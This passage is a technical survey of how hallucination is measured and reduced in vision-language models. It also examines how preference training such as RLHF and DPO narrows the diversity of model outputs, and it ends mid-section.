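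OpenCHAIR has no fixed list of categories, but it still has missing labels because the language model that judges the objects is given only the caption, not the image. If the caption is "A dragon stands near a wall" and the generated picture also has a tree in it, a description that correctly mentions the tree may lose points. Ben-Kish and colleagues acknowledge the problem. To lessen it, *AdaIAT*, a 2026 paper on reducing hallucination, uses OpenCHAIR with a judge that can also answer "uncertain" and leaves the objects judged uncertain out of the calculation.

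The same team's training method, MOCHa, also avoids a list of objects. It rewards a caption $\hat{c}$ for two things at once:

$$r = \alpha\, r_f + (1-\alpha)\, r_a$$

The fidelity term $r_f$ equals $1-2p$, where $p$ is the probability that the caption contradicts a human-written one, as estimated by a language model trained to detect contradictions. The adequacy term $r_a$ measures how similar the two captions are, which favours captions with enough detail. A penalty also discourages the model from moving too far from the original. When the team rewarded either quality alone, the other got worse. Rewarding both improved several captioning models on CHAIR and on OpenCHAIR, so MOCHa's gains carried over from COCO captions to generated images with much more varied objects.

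ALOHa, the measure from Petryk and colleagues, uses a language model to extract the objects from a caption. A program then pairs them with objects from human captions and an object detector, choosing the pairs whose meanings are closest overall. The caption's score is the similarity of its worst match, so calling a dog a wolf lowers the score less than calling it a potato. ALOHa doesn't penalize a caption for an object the caption marks as uncertain, as in "possibly a Frisbee".

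Petryk and colleagues tested ALOHa and CHAIR on captions in which someone had replaced a real object with a false one. The figures show how often each measure identified the false object:

| Captions | CHAIR | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|
| FOIL, with COCO objects | 79.0% | 40.0% |
| nocaps-FOIL, including objects outside COCO | 14.4% | 45.2% |

The errors in FOIL were made by swapping COCO objects, which are exactly the words in CHAIR's list. On those captions CHAIR was almost twice as good as ALOHa, but on the others the same measure was about a third as good. A measure or a trained model can look excellent simply because the test shares its label list.

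Scores from a language-model judge depend on which model is used. ALOHa uses a language model to extract objects from captions. On a set of captions that experts had checked for hallucinations, its average precision, a measure of how well it separates good captions from bad ones, was 48.6 with GPT-3.5, 41.5 with Claude Instant and 38.7 with Koala, an open model. Newer models would probably extract objects more reliably, but two papers that use different judges can still report different scores for the same answers. On MMHal-Bench, for example, Sarkar and colleagues used GPT-4, while other researchers use GPT-4o.

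*OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) also evaluates long captions without a fixed list. It uses visual tools to check objects against the image and needs no human annotations. According to the paper's summary, it agrees with human judgements better than earlier measures do.

### Fewer errors in captions, more under another judge

Sarkar and colleagues compared three training methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using most of the kinds of test described so far. HA-DPO uses preference pairs. EOS reduces hallucination partly by making captions shorter, by about a fifth in this comparison. HALVA, their own method, replaces individual phrases in correct answers with false ones, then trains the model to prefer the correct phrases.

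| Training | Hallucination rate, COCO captions | Hallucination rate, AMBER | Coverage, AMBER | Yes/no F1, AMBER | MME-Hall, out of 800 | Answers with a hallucination, MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 7.8% | 51.0% | 74.7 | 648 | 54% |
| HA-DPO | 11.0% | 6.7% | 49.8% | 78.1 | 618 | 60% |
| EOS | 12.3% | 5.1% | 49.1% | 75.6 | 607 | 59% |
| HALVA | 11.7% | 6.6% | 53.0% | 83.4 | 665 | 54% |

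HA-DPO and EOS both reduced hallucination in captions, measured against COCO's labels and AMBER's. On MMHal-Bench, however, both methods produced five or six more hallucinated answers than the original model. That difference would mean little by itself, but both also scored lower than the original model on MME-Hall, a set of questions about the existence, number, position and colour of objects.

One likely reason is that a model can leave doubtful objects out of a caption, but can't do so when asked a specific question, such as the colour of a car. Training that makes a model say less would then improve its results on caption tests without improving its answers to specific questions, and could even make those answers worse. The results for EOS, which shortened captions the most, fit this explanation.

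HALVA improved on every test except the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate, where it matched the original model, though its average rating there rose from 2.11 to 2.25. Its large gain on AMBER's yes/no questions isn't evidence that skill at describing images carries over to answering questions, because its training data also included yes/no questions.

AMBER and MME-Hall also give conflicting results for HA-DPO and EOS, although both cover objects and their attributes. Yes/no accuracy is evidently not a single ability that any one test can measure.

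### Do newer tests agree any better?

Recent results come mostly from methods that change how a model generates text without retraining it. These methods don't involve training labels, but their results show whether the same changes affect scores on both caption tests and yes/no tests.

*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds two adjustments to a model's internal activations, one for visual information and one for truthfulness. The table gives the share of COCO captions with any hallucination, and accuracy on POPE, the yes/no test built from COCO:

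| Adjustments | Captions with a hallucination | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 75.1% |
| Visual only | 42.4% | 81.4% |
| Truthfulness only | 34.2% | 81.7% |
| Both | 30.8% | 81.7% |

The changes go in the same direction on every test but differ in size. On POPE, either adjustment alone gives nearly the whole gain, so adding the truthfulness adjustment to the visual one adds only 0.3 points. In captions, the same addition removes hallucinations from another 11.6% of answers. A researcher with only the POPE results might reasonably have dropped one of the adjustments.

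*VIGOR* (2026) reports a method that improves both yes/no answers and captions, so gains in one format don't have to hurt the other. The method is for models that fill in the words of an answer in a flexible order instead of from left to right. It changes the order so that words with better support in the image come earlier. This improved the yes/no answers of two models and reduced the share of captions with a hallucination by an average of 6.5 points for each.

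Caption length complicates all such comparisons. *VIGOR*'s caption gains were larger with a limit of 64 tokens than with 512. *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination* (Wei et al., 2024) proposes comparing models at the same description length and measuring how quickly hallucination grows as descriptions get longer. This would distinguish models that have become more accurate from those that only write shorter captions.

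### How much of a gain depends on the list

Long and colleagues' results for the newer Qwen3-VL make it possible to compare the gains on each test across two models. The rows for captions use the caption score, and all figures are changes in points from the untrained model:

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL, COCO labels | Qwen2.5-VL, DOPA labels | Qwen3-VL, DOPA labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, COCO list | +9.1 | +6.4 | +3.4 |
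| Captions, DOPA list | +1.3 | +14.5 | +6.0 |
| Captions, AMBER | +1.6 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| Yes/no questions, AMBER | not reported | +3.5 | +1.0 |
| PhD | not reported | +6.0 | +0.8 |

Every model gained most on the list used to train it. With DOPA's labels, both models gained about twice as much on DOPA's list as on either of the other caption tests. With COCO's labels, the gain was nearly six times as large on COCO's list as on AMBER. Lower starting scores on DOPA's list left more room to improve, which may explain some of the difference for DOPA. That can't explain the COCO result, because the model scored lower on DOPA's list than on COCO's before training, yet training with COCO's labels improved its score on DOPA's list less.

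So the improvement in descriptions carries over to other labels, but it is about half as large with a list of 160 categories and much smaller still with COCO's list. The evidence that it carries over to a different judge is weaker. SCAPO's improvement on MMHal-Bench is five or six answers, depending on the labels, although its descriptions also scored higher for accuracy on FaithScore, which uses a language model too.

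Evidence that training on descriptions improves yes/no answers is even weaker. Qwen2.5-VL's gain on AMBER's questions shrinks to half a point after accounting for the effect of the description it reads. Qwen3-VL gained one point in total, and training contributed less than that if reading a description helps the model at all.

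## Do human comparisons make a model's answers more alike?

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another. It matters most for prompts with many good answers, such as a request for a joke about coffee. Hallucination rates and coverage describe single answers, so if a model gave the same good answer every time, that wouldn't worsen its results on either measure.

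An annotator who compares two jokes can't reward a model for variety, because she never sees the other jokes it would have told. Her choices could reduce variety if she prefers familiar jokes, if training makes the model almost always tell the kind of joke that a slight majority prefers, or if the two jokes are so alike that she can't express what she wants. Most of the research on these effects uses text models.

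### A preference for familiar text

Annotators seem to favour typical answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested for this typicality bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers, matched on prompt and correctness rating, and checked whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. They measured typicality as the average log-probability per token that a base model gave the answer. A base model has only learned to predict text, so it gives conventional wording a high probability.

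They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which the typicality gap between two answers predicts the winner. The weight on typicality, $\alpha$, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was more typical than the other by one standard deviation won about 59% of the time instead of 50%. The weights were slightly lower, 0.46 and 0.49, when they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness.

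The result is unlikely to be due to chance, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Clear, well-organised writing is probably easier for a base model to predict, so part of $\alpha$ may reflect a reasonable preference for better writing.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also found that the preferred answer was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time in four other preference datasets. This evidence is weaker because they couldn't match those pairs on correctness, and because GPT-4, not people, labelled one of the datasets.

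To see how this bias would affect training, suppose the reward is the answer's true quality $t$ plus $\alpha \log q$, where $q$ is the answer's probability under the reference model. Substituting this into the formula for the best policy under RLHF gives

$$\pi^* \;\propto\; q\, e^{(t + \alpha \log q)/\beta} \;=\; q^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{t/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers the last factor is the same, so only the power changes their proportions. If $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the power is 3. If the reference model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, cubing those shares gives weights of 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, so the trained model tells the jokes 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. Without typicality bias, the power is 1 and the proportions don't change.

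Using the estimate of 0.57 in this formula with $\beta = 0.1$ would give a power of 6.7, and the favourite joke would appear 97% of the time. But that estimate is for the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the reward depends on the average, then for answers of $L$ tokens the power is

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta L}$$

This is 6.7 for a one-token answer but only 1.06 for a 100-token answer. So the HelpSteer result is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't show that it's strong enough to narrow long answers to a few favoured ones.

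### How 60% becomes 98%

People also disagree about which answer is better, and training can turn a small majority into near unanimity. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked this out for a prompt with two possible answers. If a share $p$ of people prefer the first answer and $1-p$ the second, the best policy under RLHF or DPO satisfies

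$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This follows from the Bradley-Terry model, in which a 60/40 split means a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Dividing by $\beta = 0.1$ gives 4.1, so if the reference model has no favourite, the odds become about 58 to 1. The table shows how often the ideal policy would give the majority's answer, again starting from a neutral reference model:

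| People who prefer the answer | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1, where the effect is strong. The effect is much milder at 0.5, one of the settings that Compagnoni and colleagues used for image descriptions.

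In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that RLHF's distortion of human preferences remains even when the reward represents those preferences perfectly, so better reward models wouldn't fix it. They call the extreme case, in which minority preferences all but disappear, preference collapse.

They trace the problem to the KL penalty, which also passes on the reference model's existing leanings. Suppose annotators split 60/40 between two answers, and the reference model gives the majority's answer only 10% of the time. The ideal policy would give that answer 86% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 14% at $\beta = 1$. A $\beta$ that reproduced the split for this prompt would usually fail to do so for others.

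Amplifying the majority isn't always bad. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators of HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, disagree about 37% of the time, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If 40% of annotators chose the worse answer because they overlooked a mistake, a model that gave the better answer 98% of the time would be an improvement. But the formula gives the same result when 40% of people choose differently because they have different values.

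All these figures describe an ideal policy, and real training may stop well short of it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model towards each value.

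Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers soon led GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to choose the trained side on nearly all new questions, even when they had originally favored the other side. RLHF and DPO also made models choose the trained side more and more often.

The models also became worse at answering from the opposite viewpoint when a prompt told them to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested viewpoint. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly left the models' default answers unchanged.

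These experiments show that strong training towards one view can weaken a model's ability to express another. Fine-tuning on examples had this effect too, so the effect doesn't require preference comparisons. The experiments don't test whether a 60/40 split becomes 98/2, because their standard training signal was completely one-sided.

### Annotators can only choose from what they see

Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If both candidate answers are secular, an annotator who wanted a religious one can only choose between them on other grounds, such as warmth or length, so her choice doesn't show what she wanted.

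In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how common this problem is. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four answers. The team had prepared three by hand, one for each end of a value scale and one in between. The fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama-3.3-70B.

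The main analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People within every country varied widely on both scales. The team had 21 language models answer the same prompts 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to place the answers on these scales. Nearly all the models' average scores in English were on the secular and self-expressive side.

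According to the paper, the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. The team calculated this by taking the lowest model score on each scale and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure is a rough measure of representation, partly because the main analysis left out every choice in which someone preferred the ordinary Llama answer, and those choices are direct evidence that the default suited someone. The models' leaning was also weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models leaned the other way in Hindi.

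For preference data, the more important result is that the alternatives rarely appear. On average across models, only 15% of sets of four independently written answers included at least one that expressed traditional values. If the chance were the same for every prompt, about 4% of individual answers would be traditional, and only about one pair in 13 would let an annotator choose between a traditional answer and one that wasn't. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, didn't consistently help.

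Zhang, Milli and colleagues address this by generating the candidates together, so that including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling, and a short prompt asking for four responses that "represent diverse values" is enough to produce it. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer that stressed security rose from 30% to 53%.

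They tested whether this makes preferences easier to learn on three sets of candidate answers to prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset. One set came from independent samples of a single model, another from independent samples of 21 models, and the third from a single model with the new prompt. GPT-4o then played an annotator who always preferred a given value, such as traditional values. Models fine-tuned on either independent set beat their original versions at expressing that value only about half the time, as chance would produce. Models fine-tuned on the third set won about 70% to 90% of the time.

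The same GPT-4o judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so its errors could affect both. But all three sets used the same judge, so the large difference between them must come mainly from the candidates. The experiment shows that better candidates let training move a model towards a chosen value, but not that the trained model's own answers become more varied.

The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions on them divide. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

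This addresses the lack of options, but a developer who pooled all the choices and trained one model on them with a small $\beta$ would still amplify the majority's preference. A model can learn from the dataset that 40% of people want a different answer, but whether it ever gives that answer depends on the training method.

### Much of the variety is gone before the comparisons

If human comparisons were the main cause of sameness, models should lose most of their variety when trained on preferences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this on Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 text tasks and measured variety as the average difference in meaning between answers.

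They followed three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. Think learns to reason before answering, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's variety:

| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
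| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Both Think and Instruct lost more variety in fine-tuning on examples than in the two later stages combined. Karouzos and colleagues link Think's steep loss to its fine-tuning data, about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the narrowed Think model but used a broader mix of sources, and it recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety.

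DPO still had a substantial effect on Instruct, removing 23 of the remaining 62 points (37%). But a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs, so this effect can't be attributed to human taste alone. DPO's small effect on Think doesn't show that DPO is harmless, because a stage can only remove variety that earlier stages have left.

Poem experiments by Zhang, Yu and colleagues show a similar pattern. They measured the variety of poems from successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter model in Tulu-3, another openly released family. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after fine-tuning on examples and 10.8% after DPO. Fine-tuning caused the larger absolute drop, but DPO roughly halved what remained. The large drop from fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with their description of typicality bias as a fundamental cause of collapse, unless fine-tuning data has a similar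 bias.

RL-Zero's results also complicate the mathematical explanation. It trained without a KL penalty, which in theory allows a model to collapse onto its highest-scoring answer, yet it kept 93% of its variety. One reason may be that a pass-or-fail reward gives every correct answer the same score, so it doesn't push the model toward any one of them. Another may be that training didn't change the model much. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models got 50% to 61% right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

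Whether training appears to make answers more alike also depends on how diversity is measured. On a story-writing task, Think's stories scored much higher than the base model's for variety of words and phrases (0.80 against 0.23), but lower for variety of meaning (0.20 against 0.54).

### Can a model be too varied?

A model whose answers are less varied than its base model's may still be as varied as people are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses human answers as the standard instead. It calculates how likely two independent answers to the same prompt are to match, then divides the model's figure by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are more alike than people's, and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied.

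For the earlier proportions of 50%, 30% and 20%, two answers match with probability

$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$$

After sharpening to 78%, 17% and 5%, the probability is 0.64, which gives a ratio of 1.7.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models that had already learned to follow instructions. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. For programming problems, they measured how similar two programs were in structure, and the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The ratios below 1 mean that some models wrote more varied programs than people did.

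They then fine-tuned the models on real human answers. With enough data, all four models had ratios close to 1 on the surveys, and on the programming problems the ratios moved towards 1 from above and below. Fine-tuning on examples therefore moves a model towards the variety in its training data and doesn't have to make its answers more alike. This fits the large loss of variety in Olmo 3's Think model after it learned from only two teachers.

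The study also proves a limit on how much the variety of the model's answers can differ from that of people's. The chance that two of the model's answers match can't differ from the chance that two people's answers match by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, the two chances differ by at most 0.1.

This guarantee applies to models that learn to reproduce people's answers. Preference training has a different target, so more data doesn't help in the same way. With a million comparisons that split 60/40, RLHF would learn the split very accurately, but its ideal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would still give the majority's answer 98% of the time.

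Together, the studies make it hard to attribute most of the sameness to human comparisons. Typicality bias and majority preference are both plausible contributors, and the KL formula shows how training can magnify them. But models can lose most of their variety by imitating a narrow set of examples, before any comparison takes place. In earlier experiments that Skobelev and colleagues cite, the effect also depended on the task. RLHF made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change variety in instruction following.

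### What can training bring back?

One way to protect variety is to change the objective. The KL penalty does two jobs, because it keeps the model close to the reference model and also rewards it for spreading probability over many answers. Slocum and colleagues separate the two in a method called Soft Preference Learning. With $\lambda$ as the weight on spread and $\beta$ as the weight on staying close to the reference model, the best policy for two answers becomes

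$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\lambda}\; p(y)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of people who prefer answer $y$. Setting $\lambda$ equal to $\beta$ gives ordinary RLHF. With a neutral reference model, $\lambda = 1$ keeps a 60/40 split at 60/40, while $\lambda = 0.2$ turns it into 88/12.

Raising $\lambda$ also weakens preferences worth keeping. If typicality bias has tripled the exponent on the reference model's probabilities, setting $\lambda$ to three times $\beta$ would restore the original 50%, 30% and 20%. But if ordinary training had made a good answer 20 times as likely as a bad one, the same setting would make it only 2.7 times as likely.

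Soft Preference Learning worked best at intermediate settings. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF with DPO and with Soft Preference Learning, then asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The DPO model often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. Sampling from it at a temperature of 1.4 gave more variety but also produced many strings that weren't words. Soft Preference Learning with $\lambda$ at twice $\beta$ increased variety by a similar amount and damaged the text much less. They also report better results on hard mathematics problems when the model gets several attempts.

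Xiao and colleagues propose a related method that rewards varied answers without tying the model to the reference model. In theory, its best policy matches the reward model's preferences exactly, so a 60/40 split stays 60/40. In their experiments, the divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so most of the mismatch remained. This measure compares the model with a reward model, not directly with people.

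Dierking and colleagues let developers specify how often each viewpoint should appear and then maximise reward while keeping the model close to those proportions. In their experiments, this moved the balance of viewpoints on one value towards the target while increasing reward on another. The method requires someone to decide the right proportions, which comparisons alone can't determine.

Changing the prompt can recover much of the lost variety without any training. Verbalized Sampling, from the paper of that name by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, asks a model for several answers and an estimated probability for each. In creative writing, it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. For Tulu-3 after DPO, it raised the variety score for poems from 10.8% to about 30%, two-thirds of the base model's level.

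So much of the variety must still have been in the model, although ordinary prompts didn't bring it out. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is run can't fix the problem, but the change they tested was removing the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The results with Verbalized Sampling count against their broader claim.

It's less clear that the improvement comes from the probabilities. When people rated variety from 1 to 4, jokes scored 1.83 with single requests, 2.93 when the model wrote a list without probabilities, and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. Poems scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so the probabilities may have helped more with poems.

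*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the original Verbalized Sampling prompt had no advantage over a plain request for many answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage with GPT-4o, compared with 77.6% for Verbalized Sampling. With Llama 8B, the plain request reached 92.4% and Verbalized Sampling 89.3%.

### When less variety is better

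If a question has one right answer, training should make a model's answers somewhat less varied. A model that answers an arithmetic problem with 12, 15 and 19 is more varied than one that always answers 12, but at most one of its three answers can be right.

Karouzos and colleagues separated this benefit from real narrowing by measuring variety again among correct answers only. The share of the loss that remained was:

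| Task | Loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Python programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, most of the lost variety was among wrong answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as format requirements, most of the loss was among answers that were already acceptable.

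Variety among correct answers can also help when a model gets several attempts. Think solved 87.7% of HumanEval's problems on the first try, and Instruct solved 81.2%. But with 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%, probably because more of Think's attempts repeated the same solution.

A mistake can also look more certain when a model repeats it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate than taking a single answer.

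Creative writing involves a trade-off between the quality of each story and the variety across stories. Think and Instruct lost 63% of the base model's variety on the story-writing task, but a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's over 97% of the time. Someone who wants one good story would choose either of them over the base model, but a teacher who gives the same prompt to 30 students might hesitate because the stories would be more alike.

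When a model describes the same photograph several times, it shouldn't vary in whether it says there is a dog, but it could reasonably mention the lamp post in one description and the bicycle in another. The image experiments by Compagnoni, Long, Nguyen and their colleagues measured hallucination and coverage, which don't show how much repeated descriptions of the same photograph differ. Karouzos and colleagues' results don't show this either, because all 15 of their tasks were text.

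Coverage doesn't measure diversity. Suppose a photograph has eight labelled objects and a model names four of them in each description. Its coverage is 50% whether it always names the same four or chooses a different four each time. Someone who read ten descriptions would learn about only four objects in the first case, but probably all eight in the second.

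## Which other kinds of feedback avoid these limits, and what do they get wrong?

To get around incomplete labels, some developers ask people for more than a choice between two answers. Others replace the label list with detectors that can look for any object, or with models that judge whole answers. Each approach fills some of the gaps, but the automatic methods also make mistakes that a careful person wouldn't.

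### From choosing an answer to correcting it

LLaVA-RLHF applied the usual recipe for text models to images. According to Yu, Yao and colleagues in *RLHF-V*, the project trained a reward model on 10,000 human comparisons of whole answers and gave it extra text descriptions of the images. The project then trained the vision-language model on 72,000 examples with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. On Object HalBench, the COCO-based caption test, LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated in 38.1% of its answers, compared with 63.0% for LLaVA. LLaVA-RLHF also used a newer language model, so the human feedback may not explain the whole difference.

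A comparison can't teach a model something that neither answer gets right. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, two answers describe a clock tower. One gives the time as 11:50 and the other as about 11:20, but the clock reads 15:26. The answers also make different mistakes about the flags and the people nearby, so annotators have no obvious way to choose between them, and either choice teaches the model to prefer a wrong time.

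In the M-HalDetect project, Gunjal, Yin and Bas had annotators mark the inaccurate parts of an answer, then used a form of DPO to discourage those parts. The marks show where the error is, but not what the model should have written. For example, marking "11:20" as wrong doesn't show which time is correct.

For RLHF-V, annotators replaced the wrong parts of answers that Muffin, a vision-language model, gave to about 1,400 prompts. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections. The rest fixed positions, numbers, attributes, actions and other details that a list of object categories could not have covered.

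Yu and colleagues trained on pairs of original and corrected answers, using a version of DPO that gives extra weight to the corrected words:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i)\right], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma\,|y_c|$$

Here $y_u$ is the unchanged text, $y_c$ is the corrected text, and each word's probability depends on the words before it. The team set $\gamma$ to 5. If each corrected segment were three words long, about 8 of the 64 words would be corrected. Those 8 words would carry 12.5% of the weight in an unweighted average and 42% with $\gamma = 5$.

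The share of Muffin's answers with a hallucination on Object HalBench fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. Yu and colleagues also had people check 146 answers for any kind of hallucination, and 96 of those prompts came from MMHal-Bench:

| Training | Any hallucination | Object hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned on VQAv2 only | 65.1% | 34.3% |
| Corrections, ordinary DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% |
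| Corrections, weighted DPO | 55.5% | 21.9% |

The RLHF-V recipe included fine-tuning on VQAv2, a large set of short questions about images with human answers. That fine-tuning accounted for half of the overall improvement, so the corrections don't explain all of it. But the drop in invented objects came entirely after the corrections. The evidence for the extra weighting is weak, because the two-point difference amounts to only three answers.

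### What a correction leaves out

A correction doesn't need a label list, because the annotator can write anything. If she deletes the invented frisbee from the description of the park, the lamp post stays in both versions and counts against neither. The dog stays in both too, so training puts little pressure on the model to stop mentioning it. The words before the first correction have the same probability in both texts, so they cancel out of the ordinary DPO loss. Later words don't cancel exactly, because they follow slightly different text.

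The same cancellation applies to errors that the annotator overlooks. If she noticed 80% of the errors, 2.65 corrections per answer would leave about 0.7 errors uncorrected. These would appear in both the rejected answer and the preferred one, so training would neither reward them much nor discourage them.

Corrections of this kind also miss omissions. The model's description doesn't mention the bicycle, and an annotator whose job is to fix false statements has no reason to add it. Corrections therefore give no direct credit for completeness, although they also avoid penalising true statements. On LLaVA Bench, where GPT-4 compares answers with reference answers, the score for detailed description fell from 79.7 for Muffin to 75.3 for RLHF-V. On MMHal-Bench, the score for informativeness rose from 33.4 to 40.0, but neither score measures coverage.

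Correcting an answer takes more work than choosing one, because the annotator has to work out what is right, such as the time on a clock, but it may take less work overall. When Yu and colleagues replaced their corrections with 2,200 comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF, hallucination fell much more slowly as they added data. The model did about as well with 200 corrections as with roughly ten times as many comparisons. But the corrections also had the advantage of starting from Muffin's own answers, while the comparisons came from another project and presumably used another model's answers.

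### Two detectors that have to agree

Peng, Yang and colleagues, in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, use no human annotations. Their method, SENTINEL, relies on two open-vocabulary detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, which can search an image for any object that someone names. It builds its training data one sentence at a time:

1. The model that is going to be trained writes several candidates for the next sentence of a description.
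2. A language parser extracts the objects named in each candidate, and both detectors look for them in the image.
3. An object counts as real if both detectors find it and as hallucinated if neither does. If they disagree, the program ignores it.
4. A sentence whose objects are all confirmed becomes the preferred answer, and one with a hallucinated object becomes the rejected answer.
5. The program adds a preferred sentence to the description and repeats the process for the next one.

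DPO then trains the model on these pairs, using the earlier sentences as context without rewarding or penalising them.

In the paper's main example, a kitchen, both detectors find the table, the chairs and a vase. Neither finds the forks and knives that one candidate mentions, and they disagree about the spoons. DOPA's judge would have marked doubtful objects like the spoons as absent, whereas SENTINEL doesn't count them as errors. But the spoons, table and vases appear in the same sentence as the forks and knives, so the whole sentence is rejected. Comparing sentences instead of full answers reduces how much other content is rejected along with the errors, but doesn't eliminate the problem.

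### What happens when both detectors miss an object

If both detectors miss the half-hidden backpack in the park, SENTINEL treats it as invented, and a true sentence about it becomes the rejected answer, just as it would if a label were missing.

How often this happens depends on whether the detectors make the same mistakes. Suppose each one misses 10% of the real objects that a model names. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1% of the objects, and they disagree about 18%. If each detector also misses half of the objects that the other misses, both miss 5% and they disagree about 10%. The second case seems more realistic, because small or partly hidden objects are hard for any detector. Adding a second detector would then halve the number of true mentions counted as false, rather than reduce it by 90%.

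Ignoring disputed objects introduces some bias too. A sentence can be preferred only if both detectors confirm its objects, so the preferred sentences mostly name things that are easy to detect. SENTINEL also requires preferred sentences to mention at least one object from earlier in the description. This improved results on general tests, but it means a correct sentence entirely about new objects is never preferred.

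Peng and colleagues tested whether agreement between two detectors helps by training with each detector alone and counting everything it failed to find as hallucinated. Using both detectors clearly lowered hallucination on Object HalBench, though they show this only as curves, without exact figures. The test can't separate the benefit of adding a second detector from the benefit of ignoring doubtful cases. A single detector with an "uncertain" range might have achieved part of the improvement.

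### Large reductions, with no figure for coverage

SENTINEL needed only 8,600 training pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Peng and colleagues compare it with other methods on the same model, including RLAIF-V, which learns from AI feedback, and CLIP-DPO, which uses an image-text model to rank captions:

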